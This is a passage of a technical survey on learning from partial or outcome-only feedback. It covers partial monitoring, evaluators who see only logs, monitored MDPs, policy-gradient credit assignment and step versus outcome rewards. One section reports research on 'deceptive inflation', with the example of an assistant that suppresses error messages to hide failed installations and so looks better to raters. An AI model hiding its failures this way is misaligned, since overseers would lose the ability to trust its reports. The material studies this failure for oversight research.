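The same conditions determine the growth rate in a broader class of games with linear losses, according to *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (2025). Other recent work gives the apple taster many hypotheses about which apples are rotten. If one hypothesis is perfect, *Deterministic Apple Tasting* shows that a learner can keep its mistakes to at most about $\sqrt{L\,T\log T}$ without random choices, where $L$ is the Littlestone dimension. A learner that randomises can achieve $\sqrt{L\,T}$.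 In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) let the learner decide which apple to judge next. With a perfect hypothesis, the number of mistakes on $n$ apples may then stay constant, grow no faster than $\log n$, or grow as $\sqrt{n}$ or $n$, depending on the set of hypotheses. Without a perfect hypothesis, the regret is still about $\sqrt{n}$ or $n$.

### Why more data can't rescue a hopeless game

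If the user stops answering questions, the filter in the email game cannot learn. It receives no feedback, so it behaves the same way whether every message is spam or every message is legitimate. If it marks half the messages as spam, it makes $T/2$ mistakes in both cases. Any other split leads to more than $T/2$ mistakes in one of them.

A game can also be hopeless when the learner receives plenty of information. Bartók and colleagues give an example with two actions and six outcomes, where the learner can recognise each of the first four outcomes but can't tell the fifth from the sixth. Three of the outcomes are enough to show the problem:

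| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 5 | Outcome 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Loss of action A** | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| **Loss of action B** | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| **Signal** | "1" | "5 or 6" | "5 or 6" |

Suppose that outcome 1 occurs 45% of the time and outcome 5 the rest. Action A then loses 3.2 on average and action B loses 3.8, so A is better. If outcome 6 replaces outcome 5, A loses 3.75 and B loses 3.25, so B is better. In both cases the learner sees the signal "1" 45% of the time and "5 or 6" 55% of the time. After a million rounds, it would know those percentages very accurately but still couldn't tell which action is better. Whatever the learner does, in one of the two cases it loses on average at least 0.27 more per round than the better action would.

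A third action that distinguished outcome 5 from outcome 6 would make the game learnable at the $T^{2/3}$ rate, however large the loss from playing it. The size of that loss affects how fast a learner can learn, but learning is impossible only when the available actions don't provide the necessary information.

### Evaluators who see part of what happened

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study what happens when developers train an AI system on the judgements of people who see only part of its work. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to look something up online can rate the answer without seeing the pages the system read. Random mistakes by the user would average out, as they do with noisy labels, but mistakes caused by a limited view need not, because the system's behaviour affects what the user sees.

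In their model, an episode $s$ has a true total reward $G(s)$, and the person sees only an observation $o$, such as a log file. The person has a belief $B(s \mid o)$ about which episode produced that log, and values the log at the average reward under this belief:

$$V(o) = \sum_s B(s \mid o)\, G(s).$$

When the person compares two logs, they usually pick the one with the higher value, and they do so more reliably when the difference is large. Standard training treats these choices as judgements of the episodes themselves. If the log depends only on what happened in the episode, then with unlimited comparisons the system learns to maximise $V$, which is how good its work looks.

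This can lead to two failures. In deceptive inflation, the system's work looks better than the truly best policy's, and people overestimate it more. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive. In overjustification, people underestimate the system less than they would the best policy, but the system gives up real reward to achieve this.

Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures must occur if training produces a policy that isn't truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. A policy's apparent reward equals its true reward, plus the average amount by which people overestimate it, minus the average amount by which they underestimate it. The trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so it must cause more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

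The main example is an assistant that installs a graphics driver, for a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. Success adds 10 to the reward. Failure subtracts 5, or 6 if the assistant hides it by suppressing error messages. A successful installation always appears in the log, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying, so a person who sees no mention of CUDA has to guess whether the assistant failed or didn't try.

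Suppose the installation works half the time, and the person thinks a silent log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. A silent log then looks worth $-2$ to the person, the average of $-5$ and 1. A visible failure has a total of $-4$, so hiding the error makes a failure look better. The first two columns of numbers show this case. The last two show an installation that works 10% of the time and a person who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure.

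| After installing the driver | True value (works 50%) | Apparent value (suspicion 50%) | True value (works 10%) | Apparent value (suspicion 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try, and log any error | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try, and hide any error | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Bold marks the highest value in each column.

The first case is an example of deceptive inflation. Training selects the assistant that hides its errors, although logging them is better. The second case is an example of overjustification. The best choice is to stop, but the person would take the silence for a hidden failure, so training selects an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail and logs the error to avoid that suspicion.

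In the first case, hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant once the person is more than 83% sure that silence means a hidden failure. In the second case, no level of suspicion makes stopping look best. An assistant that tries and hides its errors always looks at least as good, because it produces either a visible success or the same silent log as one that stops.

The person's beliefs in this model don't adjust to the assistant's behaviour. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true reward would disappear for an ideal reasoner who knew the assistant's exact policy. Real evaluators rarely know that policy, and it changes during training.

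### When the true reward remains ambiguous

Lang and colleagues found that developers who know what the evaluators believe can sometimes correct for it. But even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of those beliefs, developers cannot distinguish two reward functions if their average values differ by the same constant for every log.

In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The person's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the person thinks them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each kind leads to the same choices as a reward of $-80$ for a success with normal logging and 100 for one with errors suppressed. A system that inferred the second pair of rewards would suppress errors. As with outcomes 5 and 6, more data of the same kind can't show which rewards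 are correct.

Their other example has no such ambiguity. An assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, an add-on. If it installs NumPy quietly, the log is the same as if it had not tried. The person also judges other episodes whose logs show exactly what happened, and those judgements determine the value of stopping after Python. The developers can then work out the value of a quiet success from the average. This assumes that an episode's reward is the sum of the rewards for the states it passes through.

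Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations with an artificial evaluator. Standard training failed in all four, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found the best policy in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback left the reward ambiguous.

### Giving evaluators more to see

Developers could show evaluators more, which would completely solve the problem in the CUDA example. If the log included the assistant's commands as well as their results, no two episodes would look alike, and apparent and true reward would be the same.

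Showing everything on every episode may be impractical, since a real log can run to thousands of lines. The email game suggests that this isn't always necessary, because the filter needs to query only a small share of its messages. Lang and colleagues likewise suggest combining a few labour-intensive judgements based on a full view with many easier ones based on a partial view.

Monitored Markov decision processes apply the same idea to tasks with many steps. A Markov decision process is a standard model of such tasks, in which each action earns a reward and affects the learner's next situation. In the monitored version, a monitor determines whether the learner sees each reward, and the learner may be able to influence the monitor. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) explains that this differs from the better-known problem in which the learner sees only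 part of its situation, because here the reward may be hidden.

In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), a learner can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees a coin's value only if it has first pressed a button that carries a penalty. An optimistic learner, which assumes that anything untested might be excellent, rates both coins equally highly and takes the nearer one. Because it hasn't pressed the button, it doesn't see the coin's value and never corrects its estimate. Upper confidence bounds work in ordinary bandit problems because trying an action reveals its reward. Here the learner must also press the button, even though it has learned that pressing it brings only a penalty in itself.

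*Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a learner that models when rewards are visible and plans which ones to observe. If some rewards are never visible, the paper replaces the usual goal of finding the best policy with a minimax goal, which guards against the worst values those rewards could have.

A complete view doesn't help evaluators who can't judge what they see. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, which a person may be able to read in full without being able to tell whether it is correct. People could question the AI system about its work, but Lang and colleagues describe getting accurate answers from it as an unsolved problem. A separate problem is that evaluators may see a correct result and miss that the system reached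 it improperly.

Lang and Forré propose interpreting feedback according to what the evaluator believed. In an early experiment, people watching a video praised a simulated robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of it. If developers know the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the praise as evidence that grasping is good, and train the robot to grasp.

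Their model describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand is holding the ball, because people don't form beliefs about every detail of an episode. The feedback determines the true reward if the evaluators' beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. For example, if evaluators of computer programs always believe that a program that runs is also safe, their feedback reveals the combined value of running and being safe, but not the value of a program that runs and is unsafe. The developers don't need to know the beliefs exactly, as long as their model can represent them and still leaves no ambiguity about the reward. Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model, but have not yet tested this.

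## Sequences of choices: exploration and credit in reinforcement learning

In most of the problems so far, a bad choice worsens the result of only one round. If a clinic gives a patient the wrong drug, that patient may not be cured, but the next patient's condition is unaffected. A doctor who treats one patient over twenty visits has a harder task, because each treatment changes the patient's condition at the next visit, and the doctor may not find out until the last visit whether the treatments worked.

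Researchers model such tasks as Markov decision processes. An episode has $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner sees its current situation $s_h$, called the state, takes an action $a_h$ and receives a reward with mean $r(s_h, a_h)$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_h, a_h)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from earlier steps that affects them. A contextual bandit is the special case with $H = 1$.

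With more than one step, the value of an action includes what it leads to. Write $V_h(s)$ for the most reward that a learner in situation $s$ can expect from step $h$ to the end, and $Q_h(s,a)$ for the same quantity if it takes action $a$ first. Then

$$Q_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s'), \qquad V_h(s) = \max_a Q_h(s,a),$$

and $V_{H+1} = 0$, because nothing happens after the last step. This is the Bellman equation. Anyone who knows $r$ and $P$ can solve it by starting at the last step and working backwards.

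Suppose a painkiller gives relief worth 0.3 today but only a 20% chance of recovery at the next visit, while surgery gives no relief today but a 70% chance of recovery. If recovery is worth 1, the painkiller's value is $0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5$ and surgery's is 0.7. A bandit algorithm that compared only today's rewards would settle on the painkiller, however many patients it had data on.

### A lock with twenty steps

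Suppose a lock opens after 20 correct choices in a row, each between a left and a right button. The learner makes all 20 choices in every attempt and earns a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 if it doesn't.

There are $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations. A learner that presses at random needs about a million attempts on average, or about half as many if it never repeats a failed combination. No method can do better than that, because each failed attempt rules out only one combination.

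If the lock also had a light that showed after every press whether it was correct, the learner would have step scores. It could press anything on the first attempt, note the mistakes and open the lock on the second. Even if every attempt ended at the first mistake, each failure would reveal the right button for one more step, so the learner would need at most 21 attempts.

Suppose instead that the light is replaced by a display, which shows the number of correct presses so far and goes blank for the rest of the attempt after a mistake. The learner doesn't know what the display means, and it still gets a reward only when the lock opens. But it can explore systematically by following the route it knows to the end and then pressing a button it has not yet tried there. When the display goes blank, the learner can use the remaining presses to check whether either button brings the numbers back.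 Each failure again rules out one button at one position, so 21 attempts are enough.

| What the learner sees | Pressing at random | Using everything it sees |
|---|---|---|
| Only whether the lock opened | 1,048,576 on average | About 524,000 on average |
| Progress on a display | 1,048,576 on average | At most 21 |
| A verdict on every press | 1,048,576 on average | At most 2 |

The display doesn't help a learner that presses at random, since its chance of making 20 correct presses in a row is the same with or without it. Choosing the best-looking button most of the time and a random one occasionally doesn't help either, though this approach worked tolerably for the clinic. Every reward is zero until the lock first opens, so no button looks better than another.

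### Are sequences harder than bandits?

The lock with a display suggests that a long task with a late reward need not take many attempts. Zhang, Ji and Du (2020), in *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?*, proved this in general for tasks with a limited number of situations. With $S$ situations, $A$ actions and $K$ episodes, their algorithm has a regret of at most about

$$\sqrt{SAK} + S^2A,$$

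up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can guarantee less than about $\sqrt{SAK}$ even in a contextual bandit with $S$ situations. Once there are enough episodes for the first term to dominate, the length of the task therefore adds only a logarithm. Jiang and Agarwal had conjectured in 2018 that the regret must also grow with $\sqrt{H}$. An earlier algorithm had already refuted them, but its running time was exponential.

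Their algorithm adds upper confidence bound bonuses to the Bellman equation before solving it. The bonus for an untested button at step 15 therefore raises the value of the 14 presses that lead to it, so the learner goes back to try it.

The answer depends on how rewards are scaled. Zhang, Ji and Du assume that the rewards in an episode are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. Most earlier work allowed a reward of up to 1 at each step, so the total over 20 steps could reach 20, and regret was larger for that reason alone. Capping the total makes a long task comparable with a bandit. It also allows the whole reward to come at a single step, as in the lock example, and such tasks are harder to analyse than those in which the reward at each step is at most $1/H$.

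They also assume that the same rules apply at every step. If the rules can change between steps, the learner has $H$ sets of rules to learn, and the regret does grow by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$. Finally, they assume that the learner sees the reward of each step and recognises situations it has met before. The lock with a display has 21 situations, the numbers 0 to 19 and the blank. Without the display, each situation has to include every press so far, which makes about a million situations. The guarantee then gives no useful bound on the regret over the first two million attempts, so it is consistent with the million attempts that the lock requires.

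*Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed the remaining logarithm of $H$. The regret is about $\sqrt{SAK} + S^8A^3$ for a learner that already knows the reward function. For the lock with a display, the second term is about 300 billion. An episode can't lose more than 1, so the bound is trivial until the learner has made that many attempts. A logarithm of $H$ is far smaller (the natural logarithm of a million is about 14), so the result's importance is theoretical. *Horizon-Free Regret for Linear Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended this kind of guarantee to tasks with too many situations to list, if the rewards and transitions are linear in a limited number of known features.

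### The policy gradient

For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, so the same situation hardly ever occurs twice. Developers therefore adjust the model's parameters, written $\theta$, in a direction that raises the expected reward, rather than keeping a table of situations.

Let $\tau$ be an episode, $R(\tau)$ its total reward and $p_\theta(\tau)$ its probability under the current policy. The expected reward is $J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau) R(\tau)$. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so

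$$\nabla J(\theta) = \sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\, R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(\tau)\big].$$

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the situations that followed them. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for the situations don't depend on $\theta$, so their gradient is zero, which leaves

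$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau) \sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_h \mid s_h)\Big].$$

A learner can estimate this without knowing how the task works. In a method called REINFORCE, it runs an episode and then raises the log-probability of every action it took in proportion to the total reward. Like importance weighting, this method is right on average but can be very noisy.

A quiz with 20 true-or-false questions, worth one point each, shows how noisy the estimate is. Suppose the policy answers each question correctly with probability $\tfrac12$ and has one parameter per question, the log-odds of the correct answer. The gradient of the log-probability is then $+\tfrac12$ for a correct answer and $-\tfrac12$ for a wrong one, and the true gradient of the expected score is $\tfrac14$ for every question. But the estimate from a single attempt multiplies the gradient of the log-probability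 by the total score, which is usually near 10, so for each question it is near $+5$ or $-5$.

The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$, a number that doesn't depend on the action. This leaves the average unchanged, because the probabilities of the possible actions always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big] = b \sum_a \nabla \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

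With a baseline of 10, the learner makes its answers more likely after an above-average attempt and less likely after a below-average one. The table shows the variance of the estimate for one question and the number of attempts needed to reduce the standard error to 0.05, a fifth of the true gradient.

| Credit for each answer | Variance | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | 26.19 | 10,475 |
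| Total score minus 10 | 1.19 | 475 |
| The answer's own score | 0.06 | 25 |
| The answer's own score minus ½ | 0 | 1 |

The variance with the baseline is $(H-1)/16$. All of this variance comes from luck on the other 19 questions, so it grows with the length of the quiz, and step scores remove it.

For a language model, a suitable baseline depends on how hard the prompt is, and GRPO's group average adjusts to that. In the version that *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ gets the credit

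$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j.$$

If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success gets $+0.75$ and each failure $-0.25$. The average includes the attempt's own reward, which multiplies the expected update by $1 - 1/G$ but doesn't change its direction.

If all eight attempts fail, every credit is zero and the policy doesn't change. The method explores only through the policy's own randomness. On the lock, a policy that presses at random succeeds in only about one group in 131,000, so the method takes as long as random search to find the combination.

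What makes the method practical for language models is that they don't start at random. If a base model picks the right continuation 90% of the time at each of 20 steps, it succeeds in 12% of its attempts:

| Chance of a correct choice at each step | Average attempts before the first success |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1,048,576 |
| 70% | About 1,250 |
| 90% | About 8 |

### The same credit for every step

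The reward multiplies the whole sum in the policy gradient, so every action in an episode gets the same credit. With REINFORCE and GRPO, that includes each token of a successful answer, whether it was part of a decisive insight or of a mistake that the model later corrected. The credit assignment problem is to work out which actions were responsible for a result.

*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment, shows how long the sequences can be. An answer to a grade-school mathematics question takes about 500 tokens, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on competition problems. In one set-up for testing AI agents on software engineering, episodes averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a wrong tool call at turn 3 ruins such an episode, the dozens of correct actions after it get the same penalty as the wrong call.

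Equal credit is correct on average. A useful action occurs more often in successful episodes than in failed ones, so its credits add up to the right total over enough episodes, as they did in the quiz. The question is how many episodes that takes.

A common alternative is to train a second model, called a critic, to predict the final reward from any point in the episode. An action then gets credit for how much it raised the prediction. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes how PPO, which predates GRPO, estimates a separate credit for every token this way. But the critic learns from the same outcome scores, and researchers have found that critics trained on long reasoning tasks tend to give nearly the same prediction at every early step.

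Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, argues that this is the correct response to the data. In his model, each later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad earlier step, shrinking its effect on the outcome by a factor of $\eta$. If the last step has an effect of strength $\Delta^2$, then $n$ episodes are enough to judge steps up to a distance of about

$$\frac{\ln(n\Delta^2)}{\ln(1/\eta)}$$

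from the end. His example is a factory line with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers, with $\Delta^2 = 0.2$. If $\eta = 0.85$, final tests can assess only the last 47 stages. If $\eta = 0.90$, the limit is 72 stages and final tests are enough for the whole line. Data extend the limit slowly. With $\eta = 0.85$, doubling the number of wafers adds about four stages.

The lock shows the same decay. For a learner that presses at random, getting the last press right after 19 correct ones raises the chance of opening the lock from 0 to 1, while getting the first press right raises it from 0 to only one in 524,288. For a learner that is right 90% of the time, a correct first press raises the chance from 0 to 13.5%. How fast the signal fades therefore depends partly on the policy, and early steps become easier to judge as the policy improves.

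More attempts at the same prompt only partly substitute for better credit assignment. Emadi shows that if the attempts' results have correlation $\rho$, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to only $1/\rho$ independent ones, the same limit that applied to language models voting on labels. *Let Credit Follow Computation* (2026) includes a small test of this. Raising the number of attempts per update from 16 to 64 increased GRPO's average score on a set of benchmarks from 57.5 to 60.2. A method that uses the structure of the network to distribute credit more finely reached 61.7 with 16 attempts. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the 1.5-point gap between the last two is weak evidence, but the finer method did at least as well with a quarter of the attempts.

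### When a total is enough

The variance in the quiz comes from the policy gradient, not from the feedback. A learner that changed one answer at a time and watched the total could work out all 20 answers in about 20 attempts. This raises the question of how much having only an outcome score slows a learner that makes the best use of it.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, study a log in which each episode has only a total. They assume that the total is the sum of hidden step rewards, and they recover these by fitting. Among a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, they choose the one whose step rewards add up most nearly to the recorded totals. They then write its estimates into the log as step scores, and any algorithm that needs step scores can use the result. For $n$ episodes, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most about

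$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, across all situations and actions, of how often the policy takes the action in that situation to how often the log records it there.

A fitted reward function can match every total in the log while overrating an early step and underrating a later one by the same amount. The proof shows why such errors do little to mislead a policy that combines the steps differently. Suppose two paths lead into a room and two lead out, and the log contains all four combinations. If the fit overrates one path in by 0.2, it must underrate both paths out by 0.2 to match the totals, and so it must also overrate the other path in by 0.2. The errors cancel on every route through the room, including any that a new policy might take.

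The log needs to cover only single steps, not whole episodes. In a log of random answers to the 20-question quiz, each correct answer appears in half the records, so $C = 2$, but the complete set of correct answers appears in only about one record in a million. Earlier analyses of learning from totals had generally depended on this much smaller frequency. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap in practice between outcome and step scores probably comes from the algorithms, not the feedback.

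That conclusion is less secure for language models. If the situation is all the text so far, then covering the last token of an answer means covering the whole answer, and $C$ is as large as the figure it was meant to replace. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for token-level training. Their result is more useful when different histories lead to the same situation, as in robotics.

They also analyse a popular way to make step scores when the learner can restart an episode partway through. It lets a reference policy finish the episode many times from each point and records how often it succeeds. It is tempting to use this success rate as the score for a step, but the correct score is the change in the success rate. Suppose a first move leads either to a hard position, where one final move always wins and the other always loses, or to an easy one, where both final moves win 80% of the time.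 The reference policy moves at random:

| Best play after each first move | True chance of winning | Sum of success rates | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard position | **1** | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 | −0.15 + 0.5 = **0.35** |
| Easy position | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.8 = **1.6** | 0.15 + 0 = 0.15 |

Bold marks the higher value in each column. Ranking the moves by success rate puts the worse one first. The changes always sum to the true value minus a constant (here 0.65, the reference policy's success rate), so they rank policies correctly whatever the reference policy is.

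### When a total hides what matters

A learner that collects its own data has to decide what to try using only each episode's total score. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ is the number of parameters in the learner's models and $C_{\text{cov}}$ measures how well a single ideal log could cover every policy. This is only about $H$ times as many episodes as a comparable algorithm needs when it sees a score for each step.

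The algorithm has to consider rewards and plans together. Chen and colleagues show what can go wrong if it fits the rewards first and plans afterwards. In their example, the learner has a real choice only at the second step, and two reward functions are possible:

| | Step 1 | Step 2, option A | Step 2, option B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| False rewards | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

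Option B has a total of 0.39 under both the true and the false rewards. A learner that happens to settle on the false rewards will choose B, see the 0.39 it expected, and keep choosing B. It never tries option A, whose total of 0.40 would expose the error. The greedy clinic made the same kind of mistake. An algorithm that looks for the combination of rewards and plan with the highest total, among all rewards that fit the data, will try A because its total is 0.40 under the true rewards.

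Another of their examples also has only two steps, but no algorithm can learn it efficiently from total rewards alone. The learner picks from a long list of directions in a $d$-dimensional space, one of which is the target. The first reward rises the closer the chosen direction is to the target, and the second falls by the same amount. The total is therefore 0.67 for every direction except the target, which earns 0.78. A learner that sees the rewards separately can use either as a measure of closeness and needs about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes. With only totals, it has to try the directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with $d$.

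The example is consistent with the positive results, because a log that covers exponentially many directions has to be exponentially long. With a score for each step, the learner wouldn't need such a long log, because it could generalise from a few directions to the rest. Adding up the rewards destroys the pattern that makes this generalisation possible.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, determined, up to logarithmic factors, how many episodes a learner needs when a fixed log records only total scores. If coverage is good, it needs about $H^4/\epsilon^2$ episodes, compared with $H^3/\epsilon^2$ when each step is scored. The extra factor of $H$ appears even in a task as simple as the quiz, with two actions per step and nothing to learn about how situations follow one another. The recorded totals in their model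 can be noisy, so changing one answer at a time no longer identifies the right answers in a few episodes. Much the same method works, with a similar number of episodes, if people compare whole episodes instead of scoring them.

These results look less consistent than they are, because the papers scale reward differently. Ren and Xie let each step earn up to 1, so a total can reach $H$, and an error of $\epsilon$ on that scale is an error of only $\epsilon/H$ on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column converts everything to totals of at most 1:

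| Result | Feedback | Scale in the paper | Episodes needed | With totals of at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Ji and Du | Step scores, own data | Total at most 1 | $SA/\epsilon^2$ | $SA/\epsilon^2$ |
| Chen and colleagues | Totals, own data | Total at most 1 | $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\epsilon^2$ | $C_{\text{cov}}\,d\,H^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| Jia and colleagues | Totals, fixed log | Total at most 1 | $C H^3/\epsilon^2$ | $C H^3/\epsilon^2$ |
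| Ren and Xie | Totals, fixed log | Each step at most 1 | $C H^4/\epsilon^2$ | $C H^2/\epsilon^2$ |
| Lower bound cited by Ren and Xie | Step scores, fixed log | Each step at most 1 | $H^3/\epsilon^2$ | $H/\epsilon^2$ |

The table omits logarithmic factors and terms that matter only at low accuracy. After conversion, Ren and Xie need $1/H$ as many episodes as Jia and colleagues, but they assume that no single step can earn more than $1/H$ of the maximum, whereas Jia and colleagues allow one step to earn the whole maximum. The last row has a factor of $H$ even with step scores. The first row lacks this factor because Zhang, Ji and Du assume the same rules at every step.

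These results assume that the total score is a sum over steps. Ren and Xie also consider an all-or-nothing score, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise, and prove that a learner with a fixed log may then need on the order of $2^H$ episodes. The lock is a task of this kind. It has the same choices and coverage as the quiz, and differs only in that its score multiplies the steps instead of adding them. A log of random presses includes each correct press half the time, but almost every record has a score of zero. By their bound, a learner needs at least 262,144 episodes to guarantee an expected loss below 1/8 on a 20-step lock.

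### Step-by-step grading of mathematics

Mathematical reasoning is more like a combination lock than a quiz, since one wrong step usually ruins the answer. But base models can already get most of the steps right, so theory doesn't settle how much scoring each step should help. In experiments so far, on small models, step scores have mostly helped, though not always for the reasons theory suggests.

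Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used GRPO to train a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school word problems. A program scored either the final answer or each step, comparing the model's calculations with a reference solution. The model answered 63.7% of problems correctly after training on step scores and 53.8% after training on final-answer scores. Before training it had answered 33.1% correctly, though without writing out its reasoning.

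Partial credit is a likely explanation for this large gap. The program averaged the step scores into one number, the share of steps that were correct. If all five attempts at a question end in a wrong answer, the outcome scores are tied and GRPO learns nothing, whereas the shares of correct steps usually differ. The gap doesn't come from better credit assignment, because GRPO gave the averaged score to every token, which didn't show which step was wrong.

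Mixing the two kinds of score didn't combine their strengths. With 10% of the weight on steps, accuracy was 49.3%, lower than with outcome scores alone. On 45 questions, only 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model. The best result, 60%, came from a mixture with 90% of the weight on steps. The step-trained model's solutions also differed more in length from the reference solutions. These measurements contradict the abstract, which also credits step scores with more valid reasoning.

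*BoT-GRPO* (2026) provides more direct evidence on credit. Its method turns step rewards into separate credits for individual tokens. A three-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 9.6% of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, on the first try and 16.8% when given two tries, compared with 6.6% and 8.7% under standard GRPO. The method also took about half as many training steps, and two other small models showed a similar advantage.

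Assigning credit more finely can help even without scores for individual steps. In *Let Credit Follow Computation*, an eight-billion-parameter model scored 69.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, compared with 64.2% under GRPO. On the 2025 AIME, it scored 16.7% compared with 13.3%, a difference of only one problem out of 30.

These experiments compare accuracy after training, while the theorems count episodes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) compares theory and experiment more directly, for training a verifier, a model that checks whether a chain of reasoning is correct. It proves that if no step is redundant, training with one label per chain takes about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as training with a label on each of the $n$ steps. For 20 steps, $n/\ln n$ is 6.7, and the measured ratio was also 6.7. The agreement is partly luck, because the theory gives the ratio only up to a constant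 factor. Where steps may be redundant, the thesis treats the two kinds of label as equally efficient.

Step scores also change the learner's objective. Emadi points out that a process with 100 steps, each correct 99% of the time, gets 99 steps right on average but succeeds completely only 37% of the time. Average step score and complete success rate can even rank models in opposite orders. A model that makes one mistake in every 100-step proof averages 99 correct steps but never succeeds, while one that gets half its proofs entirely right and the other half entirely wrong averages 50 and succeeds half the time. One precaution is to reward good reasoning only when the result is also correct. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method that does this for computer programs.

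The main obstacle is getting reliable step scores. Checking a final answer is easy when a program can do it, but the tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step rewards as harder to collect and, if badly specified, easier to exploit. *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman and colleagues, is the best-known early work on grading mathematical reasoning this way, and it relied on human labels. Later methods try to avoid that expense. PRIME, for example, derives step rewards from outcome labels and keeps updating its reward model on the policy's latest answers.

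Models trained to grade steps have a further weakness. According to *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026), they did worse on the ProcessBench benchmark than general language models that were simply instructed to grade, when the material was unlike the trained graders' training data. A fixed grader is likely to encounter such material while the model it grades is being trained, for the same reason that reward models go out of date. The paper therefore takes its step scores from a general-purpose model with no special training in grading and adds them to the credit each step gets from the outcome.

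## Success for the wrong reason

A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes gets 1/4, which is correct. A teacher who marks only final answers will give full marks, and the pupil may go on to cross out the twos in 12/24 and get 1/4 instead of 1/2. Outcome scores have the same limitation. They depend only on whether an episode succeeded, not on why, so every process that reaches the same result gets the same reward.

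The teacher's mark is free of noise, because 1/4 is the right answer and any number of other teachers would agree. The teacher can also see the result, unlike the people who judged the CUDA installation by its log. But the valid and invalid methods get the same mark on this question and differ only on others, so the harm may not appear until training is over.

### Programs that are right by accident

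Researchers met this problem when they built systems that answer questions about tables. Such a system translates a question into a short program, runs the program on the table and returns the result. Writing the correct program for each question takes an expert, but almost anyone can look up the answer, so researchers trained the systems on answers alone. Take the question of which planet has the hottest surface, and this table:

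| Planet | Average surface temperature | Rotation period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 167 °C | 59 days |
| Venus | 464 °C | 243 days |
| Earth | 15 °C | 1 day |
| Mars | −65 °C | 1 day |

A program that finds the highest temperature returns Venus, but so do one that finds the longest rotation period and one that always returns the second row. The last two are spurious programs, which give the right answer without representing the question. Spurious programs can easily outnumber the correct one. If a system considers 1,000 wrong programs and each in effect picks one of the four planets at random, about 250 of them will return Venus.

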